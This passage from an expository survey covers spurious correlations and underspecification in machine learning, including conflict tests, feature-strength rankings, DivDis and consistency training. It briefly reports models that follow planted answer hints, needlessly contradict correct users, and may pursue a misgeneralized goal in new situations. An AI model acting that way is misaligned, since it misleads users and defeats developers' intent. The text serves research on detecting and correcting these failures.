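# Steering generalization when training data cannot separate the intended rule from a spurious one

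## When two rules fit the training data equally well

A supervised learning system learns from examples labeled by people so that it can label new inputs correctly, but the examples often fit more than one rule. The usual illustration is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows in its training set stand on green pasture and most of the camels stand on sand, so a model can reach a low training error by sorting the pictures by the color of the landscape and ignoring the animal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment in which the trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. An earlier paper, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), shows similar results from a real image recognizer, which labeled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For two pictures of cows by the sea,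 it returned labels such as "water" and "beach", and the closest it came to naming the animal was "mammal".

Here, sorting by animal is the *intended rule*, the one the developer wants the model to follow on all inputs. Sorting by landscape is a *spurious rule*, one that fits the training data but that the developer does not want. If a few training pictures show cows on sand, the landscape rule gets them wrong, and the correlation between the two rules is *incomplete*. If there are no such pictures in the training data, the two rules agree on every example and the correlation is *complete*.

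### The two-dimensional case

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) illustrate the problem in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with a two-dimensional example. Each input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. Training points with label 0 lie only in the upper-left quadrant, and those with label 1 only in the lower-right. The rules "label 1 if $x_1$ is positive" and "label 1 if $x_2$ is negative" therefore both classify every training point correctly.

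| Quadrant | Training data | Output of "$x_1$ is positive" | Output of "$x_2$ is negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | label 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | label 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper right | none | 1 | 0 |
| Lower left | none | 0 | 1 |

The *target inputs*, the new inputs the developer will use the model on, cover all four quadrants evenly. Lee and colleagues made "$x_1$ is positive" the intended rule. A model that learned the other rule is right in only two of the four quadrants, so its accuracy drops from 100% in training to 50% in use.

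The two rules in the table are the ends of a range. Any straight boundary that passes through the center and rises from lower left to upper right also separates the training points perfectly. One of these is the diagonal, "$x_1$ is greater than $x_2$", which would score 75% on the target inputs. According to Lee and colleagues, existing methods learn the diagonal on this data, so a developer who wanted either rule in the table would not get it.

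Lee and colleagues give the range a formal name. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the *set of near-optimal rules* contains every rule $f$ in the model's repertoire $\mathcal{F}$ whose average loss $L(f)$ on the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

Under complete correlation, a spurious rule belongs to this set even at $\varepsilon = 0$, so a stricter standard of fit will not exclude it. The set is usually enormous, but most of its variety is harmless because rules that give the same answer on every target input are equivalent for the developer's purposes. Only the inputs on which the candidates differ, the *disambiguating examples*, can separate them, and some of these eliminate more candidates than others. In the square, a label of 1 at the point (0.9, 0.1) eliminates "$x_2$ is negative" but not the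 diagonal rule, while a label of 1 at (0.1, 0.9) eliminates both.

The correlation between the spurious rule and the intended rule can also be partial. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measures it as the share of inputs on which the two rules agree. A share of 1 means complete correlation, and a share of 0 means the spurious rule is always wrong. In a task with two balanced classes, a share of 0.5 means the spurious rule carries no information about the right answer. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of candidate concepts, which all correlate perfectly on the training data but disagree pairwise with some probability on the target inputs.

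### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more examples from the same source cannot separate the two rules. Every new example lands in the upper-left or lower-right quadrant, where both rules are correct, so their error totals stay equal at any sample size.

A formula from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, makes the point exact. They model a neural network as a compressor that looks for the cheapest description of the training labels. A candidate rule costs $L$ bits to write down, plus $D$ extra bits for each of the $N$ training examples because its predictions are imperfect, for a total of $L + N \cdot D$. Suppose the intended rule is the more complicated of two candidates but predicts better. Setting the two totals equal gives the sample size at which the idealized learner switches over to it:

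$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{intended}}}$$

If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the learner switches to it at 10,000 examples. If it saves a thousandth of a bit, the learner switches at a million. If the correlation is complete, the rule saves nothing and the learner never switches. Real networks are not ideal compressors, though Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on colored handwritten digits moved from one feature to another as the theory predicts. The conclusion about ties does not depend on the theory, since it requires only that both rules fit every example equally well.

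Held-out validation cannot separate the two rules either. A validation set split at random from the training data also contains no example on which they disagree, so both rules get the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In every area, models with matching held-out scores behaved differently on tests of specific requirements.

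D'Amour and colleagues distinguish a tie between two rules from cases where the unwanted rule scores better. For example, some image classifiers for skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink can reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignores it scores worse on held-out data. When the two rules are tied, a model can follow the intended one without losing accuracy.

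Another response is to give rare examples more weight. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method of this kind, Group DRO, which divides the training set into groups by label and spurious attribute and minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst. A closely related method, JTT ("just train twice"), gives extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. Both methods need some examples that break the correlation. The Waterbirds dataset, a common benchmark, has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and in 240 of them the bird and the background do not match. Even with so few mismatched images, JTT with settings tuned on group labels reaches 86.7% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst (its worst-group accuracy).

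Lee and colleagues then removed the mismatched images. Worst-group accuracy was 26.5% for JTT and 47.1% for Group DRO, both below the 50% expected from a coin flip. *Standard training*, which minimizes average error and adds nothing to choose between rules that fit, got 7.0%, so the model followed the background almost every time on its worst group. JTT's two figures come from separate experiments, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide, but the cause is clear enough, since a method cannot give more weight to examples that are missing from the data. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports the same failure under complete correlation for a range of earlier methods designed to help a model generalize from one domain to another.

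Standard training sometimes does better. Lee and colleagues also made completely correlated datasets from photographs of celebrities. Standard training reached 71.9% accuracy on the worst group when the label was wavy hair and the spurious attribute was high cheekbones, but only 23.0% when the label was heavy makeup and the spurious attribute was big lips. In both datasets the labels fit the two attributes equally well, so they did not determine either result.

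Recording where the training data came from also does not help choose between two rules that fit it equally well. Arjovsky and colleagues propose a method that compares several training environments to find features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the relation varies, so the method can discard the background. If the figure is 100% in both, and the camels are always on sand, the background meets the method's criterion as well as the animal does.

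### What makes a rule spurious

Suppose two developers have the same photographs of cows and camels, with the same 0 and 1 labels, and every cow is on pasture and every camel is in desert. One developer wants to identify the animals, and the other wants to classify the landscapes. The learning algorithm receives only pixels and labels. Any procedure that uses only this dataset will treat the two developers identically, so it cannot reliably give each of them the rule they want. Choosing between the rules requires information from outside the training labels, and that information must differ between the two developers.

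The same argument shows that "spurious" does not describe the data. Bell and Wang (2024) reached this view in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* after reviewing 200 papers and analyzing 65 of them closely. They found that researchers call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, when it fails to generalize, when a human would not use it, or when it does harm. These senses can conflict. For example, a diagnostic model that outperforms doctors may well use cues that no doctor uses.

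Statistics has a stricter definition, on which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but this does not match what developers want. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might still do fairly well. The survey by Ye and colleagues formally defines an attribute as spurious when it is "non-predictive" of the label, but in a completely correlated training set the attribute predicts the label perfectly. The definition works only for someone who already has in mind the right labels for inputs outside that set.

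Whether a cue is spurious depends on the developer's purpose, as chest X-rays show. Many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. Lee and colleagues trained a standard classifier on such images and measured how well it ranked diseased patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.904 for patients with a drain and 0.717 for patients without one. The drain is a spurious cue for a hospital that wants to catch untreated cases, but it is the right cue for an auditor who wants to count treated patients. Once a developer has chosen a purpose, whether a rule departs from it on the target inputs is a question of fact.

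### What settles the choice

When several rules fit the training data, the one a learner ends up with depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some fitting rules over others because of its architecture, pretraining and optimizer. The best-studied case is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest rule that fits. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed an extreme example using images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the networks' predictions depended only on the digit, and shuffling the vehicles made practically no difference. Neither combining several networks nor training them on deliberately perturbed images fixed this. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse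 Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that networks trained on these images do represent the vehicle internally, even though it has no influence on their answers. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes findings that Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have a simplicity bias, strong enough to make them fail on some specially constructed noisy datasets. Simplicity bias helps when the intended rule is the simple one, but it doesn't favor either of the two rules in the square, because they are mirror images of each other.

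A developer who does not want to leave the choice to the learner's default can draw on four kinds of extra information. The first is unlabeled target inputs. These show that cows on sand will turn up, and so where the candidate rules will disagree, but the two developers with the same photographs could also share the same unlabeled inputs, so these inputs cannot settle which rule is intended. The second is human labels for those inputs, such as a person's label for a cow on sand, which can settle it. The third is human judgment of the internal features a model relies on, which may not require any new inputs. When Lee and colleagues made heat maps of two predictors trained on the digit-and-vehicle images, one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle, on a training image that both predictors labeled correctly. Anyone who knew that the vehicle mattered could have picked the right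 predictor from the maps for that one image. The fourth is a prior, which is a model's leaning toward one reading before it is trained on the ambiguous examples. Every model has some prior, and the developer can try to shape it toward the intended rule.

Unlike a classification rule, a goal governs an agent's whole course of action, so a person can seldom check it by labeling a single input. Two goals can lead to the same actions throughout training and to different actions only in a new situation, where the agent may competently pursue the wrong goal. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and Daniels and colleagues count it among the problems underspecification can cause.

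## Testing for ambiguity and finding the rule a model learns by default

Before choosing how to steer a model, a developer needs to know whether the training data fit more than one rule, and which rule the model learns by default. A *conflict test* addresses both questions. The developer lists rules that could explain the labels, builds examples on which those rules give different answers, runs standard training, and counts how often the model's answers on those examples match each rule.

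### Running the test

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells computer code from prose, but all the code in the training set comes with Spanish text and all the prose is in English. In 2026, experimenters built this dataset and fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on it with the neutral labels X and Y. Content and language can combine to make four kinds of passage, and the training data cover only two.

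| Passage | Training label | Answer if sorting by content | Answer if sorting by language | Answer the model tended to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | X | X | X | X |
| English prose | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| English code | none | X | Y | Y |
| Spanish prose | none | Y | X | X |

The last two rows are the test, and there the model sorted by language.

Listing the candidate rules is the hardest step, because the test can only compare rules that somebody has thought of. The dataset's history is a good source of candidates, especially who wrote the examples of each class, in what format, and for what purpose. The list should include any attribute that predicts the label in every example.

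The two kinds of conflict passage need separate scores. A model that answers X to everything agrees with the content rule on English code and with the language rule on Spanish prose, so its average score looks like an even mixture of the two rules. When two features were about equally easy to learn, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs in these experiments produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model relied on, so a single run is not enough when the result is close.

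### Which feature a learner prefers, and how it uses it

When two features are completely correlated in the training data, a conflict test measures which one a learner prefers. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, call this preference *feature-level bias*. They distinguish it from a learner's tendency to use few or many of the features it has learned. A *rule-based* learner uses the fewest features that explain the labels, while an *exemplar-based* learner uses all the features to compare a new input with the examples it has seen.

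To tell these apart, Dasgupta and colleagues adapted a design from psychology. The learner sees colored shapes with invented names. Color determines the name (green things are "daxes" and purple things are "feps"), and the test item is always a green circle, a combination missing from the training data.

| Training condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner calls the green circle | Exemplar-based learner calls it |
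|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep | depends on feature-level bias | depends on feature-level bias |
| Zero shot | green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | the two zero-shot examples, and purple circle = fep | dax | dax or fep, equally often |

Color and shape are completely correlated only in the cue-conflict condition. Under partial exposure, diamonds appear with both labels, so color can explain the labels but shape alone cannot. A rule-based learner therefore classifies by color. For an exemplar-based learner, the green circle still shares its color with a dax and its shape with a fep.

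Let $A$ be the accuracy on the missing combination, counting the intended feature's answer as correct. The two measures are then

$$\text{feature-level bias} = A_{\text{cue conflict}} - 0.5$$

$$\text{exemplar propensity} = A_{\text{zero shot}} - A_{\text{partial exposure}}$$

The first measure ranges from −0.5, when the learner always follows the distracting feature, to 0.5, when it always follows the intended one. The second measure is zero for a purely rule-based learner, because the added examples already fit its rule.

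Dasgupta and colleagues applied both measures to a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the distracting feature. Accuracy in the cue-conflict condition was 19.7%, which corresponds to a feature-level bias of −0.3 toward the word. Accuracy was 84% in the zero-shot condition but 30.1% under partial exposure, so the network did much worse after seeing more kinds of example. Image classifiers trained on celebrity photographs behaved similarly, even for pairs of features that were equally easy to learn. When the classifier had to recognize men, accuracy on blond men rose from 60% to 75% after the researchers removed blond women from the training set.

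They ran no experiments on people, but expected from earlier psychology research that people would go by shape in the cue-conflict condition and by rule under partial exposure. The psychological evidence is more mixed. A 2006 review, *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, finds that people use rules when items are easy to confuse and remembered examples when items are distinct. In the experiments in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, some people extrapolated by rule and others by example. A developer's own sense of the obvious rule is therefore weak evidence of what other people will infer, and even weaker evidence of what a network will infer.

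Not all networks are exemplar-based. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied the partial-exposure test to Transformers trained from scratch on artificial data. When the models learned the examples through training, they generalized entirely by rule. When the examples appeared only in the input, as in a prompt, the models chose the two names equally often. With examples in the prompt, a pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while one with 1 billion was effectively exemplar-based. Prompting a model with ambiguous examples is therefore a poor way to predict how it would generalize after training on them.

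### Predicting the winner from feature strength

The experimenters who used Spanish code went on to test 37 features of text, including formality, capital letters, medical subject matter, sycophancy and lying, which gave 663 usable pairs. They trained on each pair in both orientations (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for 1,326 contests in all.

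They scored a contest by the model's log-odds for one feature's answer over the other's, averaged over the two kinds of conflict passage. The unit is the nat. A score of 0 means even odds, and each further nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They then looked for a single number $s$ for each feature, its *strength*, such that differences in strength reproduce the scores:

$$\text{score}(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

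As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the model will favor. If language had a strength of 6 and content a strength of 2, the model should favor the language answer by 4 nats, or about 55 to 1. When the experimenters left out one pair and fitted the strengths to all the others, they correctly predicted which feature the model would favor in the missing pair 92.4% of the time. If the model favored one feature over a second and the second over a third, it favored the first over the third 98.4% of the time.

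These figures are for fine-tuning. For *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations without changing the model, the predicted winner was right for 96.5% of pairs. Simple geometry explains why strengths work so well there. Write a passage's average activation as a baseline $m$, plus or minus a vector $a$ for the first feature and plus or minus a vector $b$ for the second. The two training classes then have means $m + a + b$ and $m - a - b$, so the probe scores passages along the direction $a + b$. A conflict passage at $m + a - b$ gets the score

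$$(a - b) \cdot (a + b) = \|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2$$

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. This is less true of fine-tuning, where some features that barely move the average activation, such as a single planted string of random characters, were much stronger than that small shift would suggest. The probe and fine-tuning rankings of features had a correlation of only 0.63, so a developer should run the conflict test with the training method the final system will use.

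The strongest features were those visible throughout a passage, such as its language or the use of digits in place of letters. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. When lying was tested against emotional tone, the fine-tuned model sorted by tone even when every sentence in the lying passages was wildly false. Someone who trains a lie detector on lies that also differ in tone will probably get a tone detector. A 27-billion-parameter model gave the safety-related features more weight, especially harmfulness, but most of them still ranked near the bottom.

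Strength does not fully predict what a model will learn. The model learned mood when trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed, and the experimenters could not find out why. An AI system carried out much of the work, and the researcher who directed it estimated about an 80% chance that the overall account is correct.

The experiments also show that breaking a complete correlation with a few corrective examples is not always enough to change the rule a model learns. Adding a third kind of passage, labeled according to the intended feature, recreates Dasgupta and colleagues' partial-exposure condition. This addition led the model to the intended answer on the fourth kind in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the unwanted feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of those failures involved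 safety-related behavior such as lying.

### Accidental correlations in large models

The conflict tests so far used datasets that researchers made ambiguous on purpose. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the data that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant becomes ambiguous by accident. Developers assemble this data from many collections, each meant to teach one behavior, and any quirk of a collection can become a cue for that behavior. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

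Murray and colleagues found such cases with a search tool that does not need a list of candidate rules. It starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a set of prompt attributes. One language model writes prompts that combine up to five attributes, the model under test answers, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. Attributes from high-scoring prompts are then more likely to be used in the next round. Of the 75 final prompts in the search for needless contradiction, 52% produced it in Haiku 4.5, 23% in GPT-5.1 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see the failure, because the prompts come from a search for failures. In most of the searches, rephrased versions of the prompts still produced failures at rates in the tens of percent, so the failures did not depend only on exact wording.

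Nobody outside the companies can trace a failure in those commercial models to its source. Murray and colleagues could do so for Tülu 3, because the research institute Ai2 has released the model's full training data. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The pattern appears in more than 100,000 training examples, and 93% of the responses to problems numbered "1." and "2." contain the phrase. The researchers trained new models on varying numbers of these examples, with and without the phrase. A model that had never seen the phrase in this data never produced it, and adding copies of the examples with the phrase removed made the phrase rarer. The habit is harmless, but the experiment clearly shows that an accidental correlation in the data caused it.

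A second case from Tülu 3 involves a true conflict between rules. About 250 training prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. "Reject false claims about inventors" and "reject any question of this form" both fit these examples. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he did not. Adding training questions with true premises reduced this error, and the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of questions with false premises. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all picked up correlations of this kind, so scale did not solve the problem. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some correlations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

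Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a conflict test for models that answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to pick out errors that a misleading feature might explain. For example, an umbrella on a sunny day can lead a model to say it is raining. For each of these questions, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the question if at least one of three models scored 30 percentage points lower when the feature was present. This left 124 correlations.

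All 15 models tested scored below chance (40.7%) on the 124 original images, with the best reaching 37.9%. Those images came from GPT-4o's mistakes, which partly explains that model's low score, but the first selection did not use the other models, and they also did badly. On the generated images with the misleading feature, the best score was 51%, while the 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a historical baseline. The paired images remain a useful design because they show, without access to the training data, that a particular feature causes the error.

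### Judging a fix

After a conflict test exposes an unwanted cue, developers can train the model to ignore it and repeat the test. A better score shows that the cue has less influence, but not that the model has learned the intended rule. Gupta, Zhang and Jin studied this difference in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026), using hints in multiple-choice questions, such as "I believe the answer is B", as the cue. *Consistency training* teaches a model to respond the same way with and without the hint. The study compared four versions, which match the model's output text, its internal activations, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the hinted answer.

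Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and measured how often a wrong hint made it switch to the hinted answer.

| Model | Type of cue | Before training | After training, range over the four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | the trained cue | 49% | 9–26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | five new cue types | 55% | 28–49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | the trained cue | 56% | 4–35% |
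| Llama-3.1-8B | five new cue types | 42% | 19–42% |

All four methods worked on the trained cue but less well on new ones, such as a planted earlier answer or misleading worked examples. The averages also obscure some cases where the effect reversed. For example, matching output text increased how often Llama followed an argument for a wrong option, from 51% to 74%.

Correct hints lost their influence too. On questions that a model got wrong without help, it had originally followed both right and wrong hints more than half the time. After training, it followed both far less, and the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points. This makes sense because a model can satisfy the training objective perfectly by ignoring every hint. Gupta and colleagues tried changing the training answers to account for whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the fix.

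The fix also depended on the hint's position. In training, every hint came before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, the methods that match activations and attention removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused. Varying the hint's position during training helped with hints at the end, but in Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the front. The attention heads that had passed information from the hint to the answer before training still caused most of the remaining errors. Resetting those heads to their values without the hint corrected 60–91% of these errors, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads.

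Gupta and colleagues recommend testing wrong cues, correct cues, and new positions on the same questions. They also ask researchers to say whether "held-out" means new questions or new types of cue, since a fix can work on new questions but fail on new types of cue.

A model can do well on new types of cue without having learned the intended rule. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on generated images for some of their correlations and tested it on correlations it had not seen. Accuracy on the original images rose from 42% to 80%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 57%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on shortcuts for much of its ordinary performance. The model may instead have learned to reject the tempting answer, because that answer was wrong in every training image. This rule fits the training data as well as "look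 at the whole scene" does, but it would fail on ordinary images, where the tempting answer is usually right. Mixing ordinary images into the fine-tuning data recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and accuracy on unseen correlations was then 71%.

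## Training several models that fit the data but disagree on new inputs

A conflict test can show that a model learned the wrong rule, but it doesn't give the developer another model to use instead. *Diversification* produces several candidates by training predictors that all fit the training data but disagree on unlabeled target inputs. In the cows and camels example, one predictor might sort by animal and another by landscape, even though nobody named either rule in advance. A person can then choose between them.

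### Why an ordinary ensemble is not enough

Developers often train a group of models, called an *ensemble*, and average their answers. The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in arbitrary details, such as their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They share the same architecture and optimizer, and so the same inductive bias. Daniels and colleagues point out that when that bias strongly favors one rule, the members often converge on similar solutions.

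Lee and colleagues looked for this effect in a three-dimensional version of the square, where any one of the three coordinates is enough to predict the label. They measured how closely each model's output followed each coordinate. Models trained independently from different random seeds all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three, much like the diagonal rule in two dimensions. Diversified models came much closer to relying on one coordinate each.

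When the members of an ensemble share weights to save computation, they can disagree even less. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tests one such design on handwritten digits and finds that its four members give nearly identical answers, even on altered and unfamiliar images. Independently trained networks disagree substantially on the same images.

However, the members of an ensemble can disagree without any of them having learned the intended rule, in which case labeled examples can't be used to pick one that has. On the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, an ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. When Lee and colleagues used a few labeled target images to pick the better member, accuracy rose only to 36.0%. Their own diversification method, with two members and the same way of choosing, reached 82.4%.

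### How often the rules disagree

Diversification depends on target inputs that separate the rules, so it matters how common these are. Daniels and colleagues define the *mix rate* as the share of target inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. For two rules $C_1$ and $C_2$, and an input $x$ drawn from the target distribution $p_T$, it is

$$r = \Pr_{x \sim p_T}\left[\,C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\,\right]$$

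With more than two rules, an input counts toward the mix rate if at least two of them disagree on it. In the square, the mix rate is 0.5 because the two rules disagree in two of the four equally common quadrants. The two kinds of disagreement can also have separate rates. Each kind makes up a quarter of the target inputs in the square, but in the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, one kind makes up about 40% and the other about 10%.

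The company Aligned AI built HappyFaces, an early benchmark with a perfect correlation in its labeled data. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. The word always matches the expression in the labeled images, but not in some of the unlabeled ones. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression, without being told which unlabeled images are mismatched. The score is their average accuracy over all four combinations of word and expression. Two classifiers that both read the word would get 100% on words and 50% on expressions, for an average of 75%, so an algorithm must score above 75% to show that it has separated the two features. The benchmark gives more credit to algorithms that can do this when only a small share of the unlabeled images are mismatched.

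### DivDis: making the answers independent

The method that Lee and colleagues developed is called DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". It uses one network with several *heads*, separate final layers that each give their own answer. The heads share all the other weights, so adding a head costs very little. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run a batch of labeled training examples through the network and compute each head's *cross-entropy*, the usual classification loss, which is low when the head gives a high probability to the correct label.
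2. Run a batch of unlabeled target inputs through the network and compute how much each head's answers reveal about the other heads' answers.
3. Compute how far each head's proportions of answers on the target inputs are from the proportions the developer expects.
4. Add the three quantities, with a weight on the second and third, and adjust the network to reduce the total.

The quantity in the second part is the *mutual information* between two heads. Let $p_i(a)$ be the share of target inputs to which head $i$ gives label $a$, and let $p_{ij}(a,b)$ be the share to which head $i$ gives label $a$ while head $j$ gives label $b$. In practice, the algorithm estimates both from the heads' probabilities, averaged over the batch. For heads $f_i$ and $f_j$, the mutual information is

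$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\, \log \frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\, p_j(b)}$$

This is zero when the two heads' answers are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one head's answer to a target input doesn't help predict the other's.

DivDis penalizes mutual information between the heads' predictions instead of rewarding disagreement, because a head could disagree with another just by inverting its answers. Suppose the first head sorts the target photographs by landscape, and the second gives the opposite answer for every one. They disagree completely, but both depend only on the landscape, so the second head has found no new feature. Each head's answers are perfectly predictable from the other's, so their mutual information is as high as if the second head had copied the first, and DivDis penalizes both cases equally.

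A head could also make its answers independent of all the others by giving every target input the same label. The third part of the training step discourages this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = \sum_a p_i(a)\, \log \frac{p_i(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the developer's estimate of how common label $a$ is among the target inputs. If the developer expects the same proportions as in training, the training frequencies will do. The total loss is

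$$\sum_i \Big[\, \text{CE}(f_i) + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \neq i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) \Big]$$

where $\text{CE}(f_i)$ is head $i$'s cross-entropy on the training data, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the developer sets. One step takes about twice the time and memory of a standard training step, because the network processes two batches. Once training ends, the developer keeps one head, usually the one that does best on a few labeled target inputs.

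### How well DivDis works

In the square, two DivDis heads first learned similar boundaries, close to the one that standard training finds. After about 100 steps the boundaries moved apart, until each head relied on a different coordinate. The better head was then much more accurate on the target inputs than a standard model. Lee and colleagues also trained 20 heads restricted to straight boundaries. Together, these heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries that separate the training points, including the diagonal. DivDis also recovered both rules when added noise made the intended rule slightly wrong on the training data.

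The harder tests use the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, plus a third benchmark, MultiNLI, altered in the same way. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", which gives a model a spurious cue. The target inputs were the original validation sets without their labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

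| Intended attribute | Spurious attribute | Standard training | Better of JTT and Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive, according to annotators | smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
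| Relation between sentences | negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

DivDis had the best result in five of the six tests. On the sixth, wavy hair, it did worse than standard training. The default model was already fairly accurate on that test, and making the heads disagree may have hurt accuracy more than it helped.

The comparison gives DivDis an advantage, because the other methods got neither unlabeled target inputs nor labeled ones for choosing a head. The ordinary ensemble with the same selection step is a fairer baseline, and DivDis beat it by 46 percentage points on Waterbirds. The term that discourages single-label answers made a smaller difference. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.5% on Waterbirds and 67.4% on heavy makeup, but it barely changed on two of the other celebrity tasks.

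On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, DivDis scored 85.6% and JTT 86.7% when the researchers used group labels to tune both methods. When they tuned on average accuracy instead, DivDis scored 81.0% and JTT 62.5%. On the ordinary celebrity data, DivDis scored 55.0% with either tuning method, while JTT scored 81.1% with group labels and 40.6% without. The main advantage of DivDis on data like this is that it doesn't need group labels.

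Lee and colleagues suggest tuning DivDis on held-out training data alone. Across the settings they tried on ordinary Waterbirds and the celebrity data, accuracy on that held-out data rose and fell with worst-group accuracy on the target inputs. Daniels and colleagues expect this relationship to fail when the spurious feature perfectly predicts the label in training, because a head that uses only that feature then gets a perfect score on the training distribution. In their experiments, the loss on held-out training data was roughly uncorrelated with DivDis's error on the target inputs.

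DivDis had mixed results on the chest X-rays. Lee and colleagues used unlabeled images, half of which showed a drain. DivDis raised the ranking score for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, while the score for patients with one fell from 0.904 to 0.902. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, but most of it remained.

Camelyon17 is a larger test in which a model must recognize tumors in tissue images from a hospital that supplied none of its labeled training data. Given 455,954 labeled and 600,030 unlabeled images, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabeled data.

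Two heads are too few when the data contain more than two candidate features. Lee and colleagues also trained on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing, and a vehicle or animal. Each of these features predicted the label perfectly in training. For each feature, Lee and colleagues recorded the best head's accuracy on collages where the features varied independently.

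| Feature | DivDis, two heads | DivDis, four heads | Best achievable with the same kind of network |
|---|---|---|---|
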